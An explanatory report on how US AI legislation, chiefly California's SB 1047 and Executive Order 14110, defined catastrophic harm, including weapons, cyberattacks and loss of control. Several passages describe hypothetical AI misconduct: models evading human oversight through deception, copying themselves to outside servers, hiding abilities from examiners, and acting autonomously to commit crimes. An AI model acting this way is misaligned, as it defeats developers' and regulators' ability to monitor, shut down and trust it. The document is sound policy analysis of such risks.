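# How AI Safety Bills Define Catastrophe: Weapons, Cyberattacks and Loss of Control

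## Why did AI safety bills have to say what a catastrophe is?

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law on the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies build and which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. American legislators began writing such bills in 2023. The best known early bill is California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed later that year. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's digest in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), developers would have had to "put appropriate safeguards and policies into place to prevent critical harms".

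An AI safety bill has to specify which models it covers and what their developers must guard against. Bills usually identify the covered models by the computing power used to train them. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* estimated that a model above this threshold would cost over $100 million to train and would be substantially more powerful than any system that existed at the time. Because a computing threshold doesn't identify the harms developers must prevent, the bill has to define those separately.

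These bills mostly require companies to test a model before release, plan for bad results and report to the authorities. Each duty needs a named harm. A general-purpose model covers so many subjects that nobody can test it for everything. A company needs chemists to test whether the model helps a novice make a nerve agent, and different people and data to test whether it treats loan applicants unfairly. A safety plan has to state which test result would make the company hold the model back, and the company can't choose that result without naming a harm. When reporting to the state, a company without a definition could justify sending every wrong answer its chatbot gives, or nothing at all.

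A definition of catastrophe matters most when a bill can block the release of a model. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have prohibited companies from releasing models that "pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harms". Companies can't obey that rule, and courts can't enforce it, without knowing what counts as catastrophic.

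A definition of catastrophe can cover two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of control. *Misuse* is harm that a person causes with the help of an AI system. For example, someone with no laboratory training might use a chatbot's instructions to grow and spread a dangerous virus. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user, whether or not harm follows. For example, a model running on a company's servers might copy itself to an outside machine and keep running there after staff switch off the original. Criminal law and security agencies are used to cases with a culprit, as in misuse, but loss of control may involve no human wrongdoer and, when it happens, no victim.

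### The charge of science fiction

Critics who dismissed the bills as science fiction mostly had loss of control in mind. They meant that machines turning on their makers existed only in films such as *The Terminator*. Some added that such talk helped AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. A Los Angeles Times columnist made that complaint in March 2023, before any of the bills, writing of a "science fiction-infused marketing frenzy" around ChatGPT and suggesting there was more to fear than killer robots.

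Two months later, on May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, gave the critics a better target by publishing a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

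The sentence did not explain how AI might cause extinction. It mentioned pandemics and nuclear war only to indicate scale, so readers who wanted a mechanism had to imagine one, and most people's nearest source was films. The organisers had kept it short on purpose. Their preamble, which DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. It did, but having chief executives among the signatories also revived the older suspicion. On the day of release, the Los Angeles Times raised the question of whether the statement was a marketing ploy in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023).

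Wiener introduced SB 1047 nine months later. One of its three sponsors (in California, outside groups that formally back a bill) was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the body behind the statement. This connection made it easy for opponents to present the bill as a law against extinction by robots.

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut opened a hearing on AI regulation on July 25, 2023 by insisting that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy", as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *The Future is Here* (2023). He and his colleagues lacked a list of dangers that sounded like something a Senate committee already dealt with, and one of the witnesses that day provided one.

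### Amodei's testimony and Wiener's outline

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). Short-term risks, such as bias, privacy and misinformation, were already present or imminent. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when people might misuse AI systems "to cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks would follow as systems gained autonomy and became harder to control, and could eventually threaten humanity as a whole.

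Amodei asked the senators to focus on the middle group. He cited a six-month study in which Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts examined whether AI systems could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this that there was a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He described the findings only in outline and offered senators a private briefing on the rest. Congress therefore received the most influential early claim about AI and bioweapons as a forecast and a company's summary of its own unpublished work. That does not make the claim wrong, but the public could not check it at the time.

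Amodei still counted loss of control as a risk. He said the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" but were "at least potentially real", and mentioned that he had signed the extinction statement. He put them second because he thought they were too abstract and distant for policy to address, and that lawmakers might do better to start with nearer dangers, which could "serve as practice" for the later ones.

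Some of the practice gained on bioweapons would carry over to loss of control. Tests at regular checkpoints, outside audits and strong security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would help against either danger. But the specific tests carry over badly, because a model's refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen reveals very little about whether it would deceive an examiner. Amodei recommended giving national security risks "top priority in testing", but he said the tests could also measure "the capacity for autonomous systems to escape control".

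Headlines about the Senate hearing focused on weapons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported Amodei's view that the medium term held the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". The Indianapolis Business Journal headlined its account *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, although another witness, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had told the hearing that AI was harder to understand and control than other powerful technologies.

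Seven weeks after the hearing, Wiener published an outline for a California law, SB 294. It was an intent bill, in which a legislator states the aims of a law, collects comments, and writes the legal text later. TIME reported that it was less than three pages long and set no computing threshold. The law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* that it did not define "frontier" models either. But it did have the basic structure of the later bills. Developers would test their most advanced models, disclose what they planned to do if the tests revealed danger, and face liability for failing to take precautions.

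The harms in the outline came partly from the list that Amodei had used. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener warned that future models could lower the barriers to large-scale harm through "the misuse of biology, chemical weapons, and other dangerous technologies", and that users could already prompt some models to write working cyberattack code. It is hard to tell whether Wiener's staff took the list from Amodei's testimony or from the same circle of experts. They had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Amodei had mentioned to the Senate as a developer of tests for whether models can escape control.

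The outline also covered more than its examples. TIME quoted its concern about "dangerous or even catastrophic unintended consequences" of developing or deploying frontier models, and Wiener's office called for tests in its release that covered unintended consequences as well as malicious use. An unintended consequence could be an AI system escaping its operators or, equally, a badly designed one failing in a hospital. Nobody had to choose between these meanings in September 2023, because an intent bill is not binding.

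### The three limbs of Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the first American text with legal force to put the list into a definition. Its key term is "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. "Dual-use" is an older term from export control for goods with both civilian and military applications.

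The definition works in steps. The model must be large, with at least tens of billions of parameters, and applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that carry a "serious risk" for the country's security, its economy, or the health and safety of the public. Three examples of such tasks follow, and lawyers call each of them a limb:

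- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The CBRN limb is about misuse, since it concerns the barrier facing non-experts who want such weapons. It is also an early legal statement of what researchers call *uplift*, meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. The cyber limb doesn't specify whether a person or the model runs the operation. The third limb mentions no weapon or attacker. Its wording is loose enough that a lawyer could argue it also covers a person who uses a model to evade supervision, but the order's reporting requirements suggest that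 it concerns the conduct of the model itself. Until the government issued guidance on testing, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on software vulnerabilities, and on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". A model that replicates itself is the standard example of loss of control.

So the template that later drafters worked from covered more than misuse, and its own drafters regarded evasion of control as a security issue. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in its annotations that the definition highlighted three potential national security risks, including evasion of control (CNAS 2023).

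The order's definition introduced its three risks with the words "such as by", which made them examples, so a model that posed a serious risk of a fourth kind would also have qualified. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards. The definition also referred to easy modification, which Paul Scharre of CNAS explained by noting that anyone with a copy of a model can often train its refusals away for a few hundred dollars. The order defined a capability, with no threshold for deaths or damage, whereas most later bills define an outcome.

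In practice, the amount of computation used in training decided who had to report, not the capability test. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to work out technical conditions, and until then it applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also set up a separate programme for biology, with an evaluation by the Department of Homeland Security, a study by the National Academies and new screening rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA. It set up another for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. It included evasion of control in the definition and in the test reports, but set up no programme for it.

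President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of President Biden's other actions. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gave no reason specific to AI. By then the definition had already influenced SB 1047, which Wiener said drew heavily on Biden's order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*.

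### A narrower line in Congress

Members of Congress were writing bills too, and two of them kept the weapons while leaving out the third limb.

The smaller bill, the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, lapsed. It would have amended the Public Health Service Act to make the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response assess whether people could use AI "intentionally or unintentionally to develop novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons, or chemical weapons", according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and bills. The word "unintentionally" covered accidents, such as a researcher making something more dangerous than planned. The bill described a catastrophe without using numbers, as biological agents that lead to "sudden, extraordinary loss of life" and sustained damage to governments, economies or global security. It did not need a more precise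 definition because it placed no duties on AI companies.

The other bill would have placed heavy duties on companies, and it defined the risks it covered much more narrowly. Senator Mitt Romney of Utah introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) on December 19, 2024, with Senators Reed, Moran, King and Hassan. It proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. A developer would have to evaluate a frontier model before deployment and submit the results to the Office, which could take up to 90 days to review them. The Office could then prohibit deployment if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

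That list of five risks recurs throughout the text. In AGORA's copy of the 2024 Act, the head of the Office "may not require" developers to test for any other risk. A second clause applies the same limit to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. The definition of red-teaming also requires that the faults relate to the five risks, although it mentions "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which sounds as if it could cover loss of control.

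The evaluations would also have focused on what a person could do with a model. The Office would have had to set a "baseline risk", a measure of how well a person could create one of the five threats without a frontier model, and the evaluation would then have measured any increase over that baseline. This is the same idea of uplift as in Executive Order 14110, but defined more exactly. A model under evaluation might hide its abilities from the examiners or try to copy itself off the company's servers. The Office could perhaps have treated this as a cyber risk if it involved breaking into other computers. Otherwise, the Office would have had no power to ask for the test or stop the release. It could only have written about the matter in a study for Congress, due every two years, on "unforeseen challenges and new risks".

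The sponsors had an understandable reason for the limit. An office that can keep a product off the market has a lot of power, and a closed list assures companies that it will not use that power to refuse a model for political bias or rudeness. Broad, open-ended language had caused few problems in the California outline or the biosecurity bill because neither could prohibit anything.

### Why national security language suited legislators

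Drafters usually prefer to borrow definitions from existing statutes, because these come with case law, regulations and officials who know how to apply them. They had plenty to borrow for weapons and cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and took its definition of critical infrastructure from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. Romney's bill identified the computer chips it covered by their export control numbers. But no statute had a comparable definition of an AI system that evades oversight.

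The same was true of agencies. Romney's proposed Office was to work with eight named bodies, including the Department of Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA). Most of them had spent years working on at least one of the five risks. For tests of whether an AI could escape control, Amodei could point in 2023 only to nonprofit organisations that were "attempting to develop such tests". Wiener's task was harder because California has no equivalent of the National Nuclear Security Administration. He told TIME about his outline, "I don't think there's an agency that, tomorrow, could implement this."

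Precedent helped as well, because governments have long licensed or inspected private organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and nuclear material, and a legislator could present an AI bill as another case of the same practice. At the July 2023 hearing, Bengio recommended international cooperation modelled on the rules for nuclear technology. The findings in Romney's bill named "terrorists or adversarial nation state regimes" as those who might exploit AI, language that members of both parties readily use. The bill's five sponsors were two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent.

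Defining catastrophe brought Wiener allies of a kind that the extinction statement had not. His release on SB 1047 quoted Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Shanahan praised the bill for addressing "the most dangerous, near-term potential risks". Weber worried that an adversary might steal a powerful model. Neither man's quoted remarks mentioned an AI escaping human control.

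This convenience narrowed the bill. Romney's bill kept the risks from the order issued fourteen months earlier that already had a statute and an agency, but left out evasion of control, which had neither. The sponsors cited officials and testimony about weapons and bad actors, and based the bill on that evidence. Nothing in its findings suggests that they had examined evasion of control and decided it wasn't a real risk.

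The language has also lasted. On June 2, 2026, President Trump, who had revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed his own order on advanced AI. It asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the NSA decides which systems count as a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that some of the new order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's, and that the new order treats advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools.

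## What counted as a critical harm in California's SB 1047?

SB 1047 covered much the same dangers as Executive Order 14110, but its final text defined them by the resulting harm to people or property, which it called "critical harm". Almost every duty in the bill depended on that term. The bill required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a model, explaining how they would keep the risk of critical harm from becoming unreasonable. Before releasing the model, they had to assess whether it could cause such a harm or help someone else cause it.

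Both houses passed the final text in the last days of August 2024. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) has four limbs:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon leads to mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure lead to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and a model either carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
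- a model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or the same amount of damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it;
- some other grave harm of comparable severity befalls public safety and security.

A harm counted only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, had "caused or materially enabled" it. By August the bill covered a model above the computing threshold only if its training had also cost more than $100 million. If somebody heavily retrained a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million, the bill treated the result as a new covered model.

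### What had to happen, and who had to act

The weapons clause had the same wording in the final text as in the bill that Wiener introduced. It names no actor, so the maker of the weapon could be a terrorist cell, a government or, in principle, an AI system that orders the materials and directs a laboratory by itself. The clause also requires mass casualties, a term the bill leaves undefined. Property damage alone doesn't qualify, however great. A radiological device that made a port unusable for years without killing many people could have counted only under the catch-all for other grave harms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, wanted the weapons clause to cover property damage too, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2. The final text did not include that change.

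The cyberattack clause covers attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts itself or that a person conducts with a model's instructions. The bill defines critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health in California. An attack on a chain of clothing shops would not count under this clause, however much money the owners lost.

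The reach of the cyberattack provision depends heavily on the word "precise". A step-by-step plan for attacking one company's control system counts as precise instructions, but the general principles of network intrusion do not, even if a person who learns them from a chatbot later attacks a power company. A less clear case is a model that finds an unknown flaw in a water utility's software and describes it to a user, who works out the attack alone. The model has supplied the hardest part of the attack without giving instructions for it. The cyberattack provision does not clearly cover that case, though a court might have brought it under the catch-all.

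The autonomy limb covers damage done by the model itself. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which the law does not attribute to software, so the bill compares the model's conduct with a human's. The same conduct by a human must be a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, so the limb would not apply if a model helping to run a power grid made a careless mistake and people died in the blackout. Soliciting or aiding and abetting such a crime also counts, so a model could meet the test by hiring a person to do the physical work.

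This part of the definition does not require the model to disobey anyone. Suppose a thief tells an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) to empty as many bank accounts as it can, and leaves it running for a week. This is misuse, but the agent has acted with limited human oversight and done what would be theft if a human did it. The provision would also apply if nobody had told the agent to steal, so it covers both loss of control and some kinds of misuse, and a prosecutor would not have to work out which had occurred.

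The catch-all requires only that a harm be as severe as the others, without specifying an actor or a method. In February it covered "other threats to public safety and security", but by late June "grave harms" had replaced "threats". The change matters for loss of control because a threat can exist before anyone gets hurt. An AI system that had copied itself onto outside machines and done nothing further might have counted as a threat, but it is much harder to call that a harm.

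### Causation, and the developer's part in it

For a harm to count, the model had to have "caused or materially enabled" it. The August amendments added "materially". The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the word means a significant contribution, and that courts would probably have required one anyway.

The bill also excluded any harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. Because storing was included, harm could still count if thieves copied an unreleased model from a badly protected server and used it in an attack. A separate exclusion applied when a covered model was part of other software but did not contribute materially to the software's ability to cause harm, such as when a hacker's program used the model only to translate its menus.

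The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, by the bill's supporters, predicts that judges would link a harm to the developer by looking for a "but-for cause", an act without which the harm would not have happened, and asking whether a malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. In cases of misuse, this can be hard to answer because skilled attackers might have succeeded with textbooks and enough time. The summary discusses only malicious actors, but the same test would have been much easier to meet in a case of loss of control, where a model acts by itself, because the model could not have acted if the developer had never built it.

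### From hazardous capability to critical harm

FastDemocracy, a website that tracks state legislation, lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between March 20 and August 22, 2024. Wiener introduced the original version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on February 7. Its main term was "hazardous capability", which meant a model's capability "to be used to enable" one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model. That version also used "critical harm", but only to refer back to the same list.

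The February bill relied on the fact that testers can look for a capability in a model before anything has gone wrong. Before training began, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. Developers that could were exempt from most of the other duties. In the April 16 version, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

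The California Chamber of Commerce objected that this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they had to make the determination before the model existed but could not know its capabilities without testing it. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that a developer unable to make the determination could still train its model if it took the required precautions, and that most developers would probably be in that position.

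The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the objection more seriously. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, its staff called the timing confusing and proposed abolishing the exemption. They also saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill whose premise was that all models above a certain size were risky. But *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone worried about AI risk, argued that removing the exemption raised the cost of the bill without improving safety.

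The same amendments replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout the bill. The committee explained that the bill alternated between the two terms, that both relied on the same list, and that using only one would simplify the language.

The old phrase "to be used to enable" implied a user, even in the autonomy limb, where there might not be one. The new phrase, "caused or enabled", could also cover a model that causes a harm directly. The rules on training and release changed in a similar way. The February version required a developer to refrain from training a model if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The matching rule on release mentioned only an individual. Read literally, it did not stop a developer from releasing a model that might cause a critical harm on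 its own.

The committee rewrote the release rule because it doubted that the word "refrain" amounted to a ban. The rewrite also removed the reference to an individual, and the final version prohibits release if there is an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The committee did not mention loss of control when explaining this change, so the wider coverage may have been a side effect.

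The bill still required developers to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to act on the risk before any casualties occurred. But the final text allowed their testing to take safeguards into account, which had made no difference under Biden's order, so a model with dangerous knowledge could pass if its safeguards were reliable.

### What the amendments changed in each clause

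The table shows the main wording at four stages. The June 18 row gives the committee's proposed text, which came before the printed version of June 20.

| Stage | Cyberattacks | A model acting by itself | What the developer had to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage through any conduct that would violate the Penal Code | For an exemption, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
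| June 5 | No change | Adds bodily harm, theft or harm to property, and a human "with the necessary mental state" | For an exemption, "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability |
| June 18 | Adds mass casualties as an alternative to damage | Adds mass casualties; limits the crimes to serious or violent felonies | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
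| Final text | Adds that a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions | Limited human oversight; crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Reasonable care |

Until June, the bill's cyberattack clause did not cover an attack that killed hundreds of hospital patients but caused less than $500 million in damage. The committee's amendment closed that gap. The requirement that a model provide precise instructions entered the text later, between June 20 and mid-August. It is not among the main August changes that thezvi lists, so it probably dates from the July 3 version. The reason for it is unclear. It narrowed the clause, since a model could help an attacker a good deal without giving precise instructions.

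The autonomy provision became narrower and then wider. The February wording could have covered a model that caused $500 million of damage through a long series of petty offences. Developers could also have argued that a model cannot violate the Penal Code because it has no state of mind. The California Legislature addressed that argument on June 5 by adding the imaginary human's mental state to the test. Two weeks later the committee limited the provision to serious or violent felonies. California law reserves those labels for a list of grave offences such as murder, robbery and arson, so a model that committed an enormous fraud might not have been covered.

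The final text removed that limit and replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Under the earlier wording, a developer could have argued that any human involvement, such as an employee checking a log once a day, meant the model had not acted autonomously. The final wording weakens that defence because it covers conduct with some human involvement, as long as that involvement is limited.

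#### The exclusion for public information

The February bill counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", and it applied this test to every harm on its list. This uplift test works well for instructions for making weapons, but the Assembly committee noted that it worked badly for machines that act on their own. In the committee's example, an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree might fall outside the bill, because its creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

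Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore limited the exclusion to harm from otherwise publicly accessible information that a model outputs. After this change, it made no difference whether a human could have done what an autonomous model did.

The committee called its own solution imperfect. It feared that developers would in effect gain some of the protection of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It also pointed out that information online might have come from another advanced AI. Wiener promised further work on the clause.

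The final text excludes information only if it is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. A technique in an archive that only a specialist could find would probably not qualify. A developer also could not excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gave the same answer. If a website copied its text from a covered model, the clause does not settle whether the website or the model is the source.

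#### The standard of care

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that the June 5 version eased the exemption test from "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "provide reasonable assurance". That version also specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The safety protocol had required reasonable assurance since February, and the committee kept that standard when it abolished the exemption.

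In August, amendments replaced the bill's earlier standard with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. According to thezvi, who considered the new standard more relaxed, Anthropic was behind many of the amendments, which followed a letter in which the company offered to support the bill if it was amended. In their summary, the bill's supporters defined reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, and noted that existing law already required it.

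Reasonable assurance concerns whether the developer has good grounds for confidence in the model, while reasonable care concerns the developer's behaviour. Under the final text, a court would consider the quality of the safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A careful company could then defend itself after a catastrophe by showing that it had done what good companies do. But the bill separately banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had taken every sensible precaution.

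### The shutdown duty

The bill also addressed loss of control outside its definition of critical harm. From its February version onwards, it required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, which the Senate Judiciary Committee called a "kill switch". A company needs this ability when the model itself is the problem. A shutdown can also help against misuse, for instance when thousands of people discover the same way round a model's safeguards, but a company can usually stop a misbehaving customer by closing the account.

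The first version required the ability to stop the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in a person's custody, control or possession. This alarmed people who work with open models, because developers publish the weights of these models for anyone to download and cannot switch off a downloaded copy. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the requirement would impede open release.

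The June committee amendments limited the shutdown duty for modified and copied versions of a model to those the developer controls, and the final text applied the same limit to the original model. The committee explained that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than into the model itself. It wrote in its analysis that developers would only have to be able to shut down "rogue models they themselves control".

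Under that phrase, the duty no longer applies to a rogue model once it has left its developer's control, which is when it is most dangerous. The committee had narrowed the clause to protect open models, but the same wording also excludes a model that copies itself to someone else's server. Thezvi, who defended the bill, conceded that nobody could shut down every copy of an open model in an emergency.

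A second duty covered some of the gap by requiring companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. It applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a stolen or escaped copy may take far less. The bill also did not specify when anyone had to carry out a shutdown. Developers had to describe their own conditions for one in the safety protocol and consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure that relied on the model.

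### The incidents that developers had to report

SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General. An incident could occur in any of four ways:

- a model autonomously does something that no user requested;
- somebody steals, misuses or accidentally releases a model's weights, or gains unauthorised access to them, or the weights escape;
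- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- somebody uses a model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The bill's list of AI safety incidents begins with autonomous behaviour and includes "escape" alongside theft. These are the bill's plainest references to loss of control. An event can count as an incident even if nobody was hurt and no human meant any harm.

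The Legislature added conditions to the list of reportable events over time. The February version required a developer to report any "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested. The April 16 version dropped the words "sustained" and "unsafe", so a single act could qualify, but the behaviour had to materially increase the risk of somebody using a hazardous capability. The June amendments extended a similar condition to the whole list. In the final text, an event counts only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm".

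If a model copied itself from its developer's servers to a rented machine, and engineers found and deleted the copy an hour later, the February bill would have required the developer to report the escape. Under the final text, the developer could argue that the escape had not demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. This argument would be weak for a model that could design pathogens and stronger for one with no known dangerous abilities. In either case, the developer would be the first to judge whether its own failure had to be reported.

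Another reference to loss of control disappeared during the year. The February bill required developers to review their safeguards regularly to ensure that "the covered model or its users" could not remove or bypass them. The final text still requires an annual review, but not for that stated purpose. But the April version added a requirement, still present in August, that testing address the possibility of someone using a model to modify models or create new ones in a dangerous way.

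### Was it a misuse bill?

Many readers would have known SB 1047 as a bill about misuse. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) described guardrails to stop people from misusing AI for cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power plants. *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, named weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as the threats.

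Good evidence supports this description. Morgan Lewis took its wording from the bill's findings, which warn of AI's "potential to be used" to create new threats and give only weapons as examples. The Senate Judiciary Committee identified the central focus as the potential for harm "in the hands of malicious actors". The exclusion for public information makes sense only if a person receives the information and acts on it. The definition names two methods of attack, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and security agencies expect people to attempt both.

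The operative text supports the case against more strongly than the findings do. The autonomy part of the definition requires no human wrongdoer, and half of the cyber part concerns a model that conducts the attack itself. The bill also required developers to report model behaviour that nobody had requested. Even the finding about weapons opens with the condition that AI is "not properly subject to human controls". The Assembly committee went further in June, praising the bill as a strong framework for dealing with a loss of control over autonomous AI that might end in human extinction. It described that danger in the words of an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. Two committees of the Legislature had described the bill in nearly opposite terms, eleven weeks apart.

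The bill's changes between those hearings don't explain the difference, because the February text already contained the autonomy clause, the shutdown duty and the reports of autonomous behaviour. The Senate committee had described the bill's emphasis, and the Assembly committee had described the danger it feared most. The label "misuse bill" fits the examples that Wiener's drafters chose but misdescribes what the text covered. Under the final definition, the attacker's identity mattered much less than the size of the harm. A model's escape from its developer's control was neither a critical harm nor a reportable incident unless it caused such a harm or demonstrably made one more likely.

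## Did naming bioweapons and blackouts answer the charge of science fiction?

Wiener presented SB 1047 as a misuse bill. In August 2024, when a senior member of his own party in Congress complained that the bill dealt with hypothetical dangers, Wiener replied that it focused on pathogens and cyberattacks, not anything out of *The Terminator*. This did not persuade the bill's best-known critics, many of whom thought an AI-assisted plague was hypothetical too. Governor Newsom took the dangers more seriously than they did and vetoed the bill mostly on other grounds.

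### The letters of August 2024

On August 7, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" (House Science Committee, 2024). Existential risks threaten the survival of humanity. Her examples of demonstrable risks were misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes made without consent, environmental damage and lost jobs.

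Lofgren then said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models led to mass casualties or harmful weapons, and cited a paper on the social impact of openly released models. She also pointed out that developers did not yet have standard tests to confirm that a model might cause a critical harm. Her complaint about hypothetical risks therefore covered the dangers named in the bill as well as extinction.

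Wiener replied four days later that certain opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" worried about "science fiction" threats. He wrote that the bill addressed "severe and very tangible risks", such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that would shut down the electric grid or the banking system. "Terminator" risks were "not the focus of this legislation", whatever the merits of the debate about them. He described the harms it covered as catastrophic, "though not necessarily existential".

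He cited an expert who had tested one model intensively and had told Bloomberg that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon, and he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named CBRN weapons as a potential threat from their own models. This was serious support, but it was largely expert opinion and forecasts, and Lofgren had asked for scientific evidence of harm.

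Wiener's phrase "not the focus" was accurate about the bill's emphasis, but his letter didn't mention the provision on autonomous conduct. He told Lofgren that the bill dealt with the same types of risks as President Biden's executive order, which also listed evasion of human control. His office gave a fuller description after the veto in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, which listed dangers ranging from cyberattacks and weapons to AI that might "unleash automated crime".

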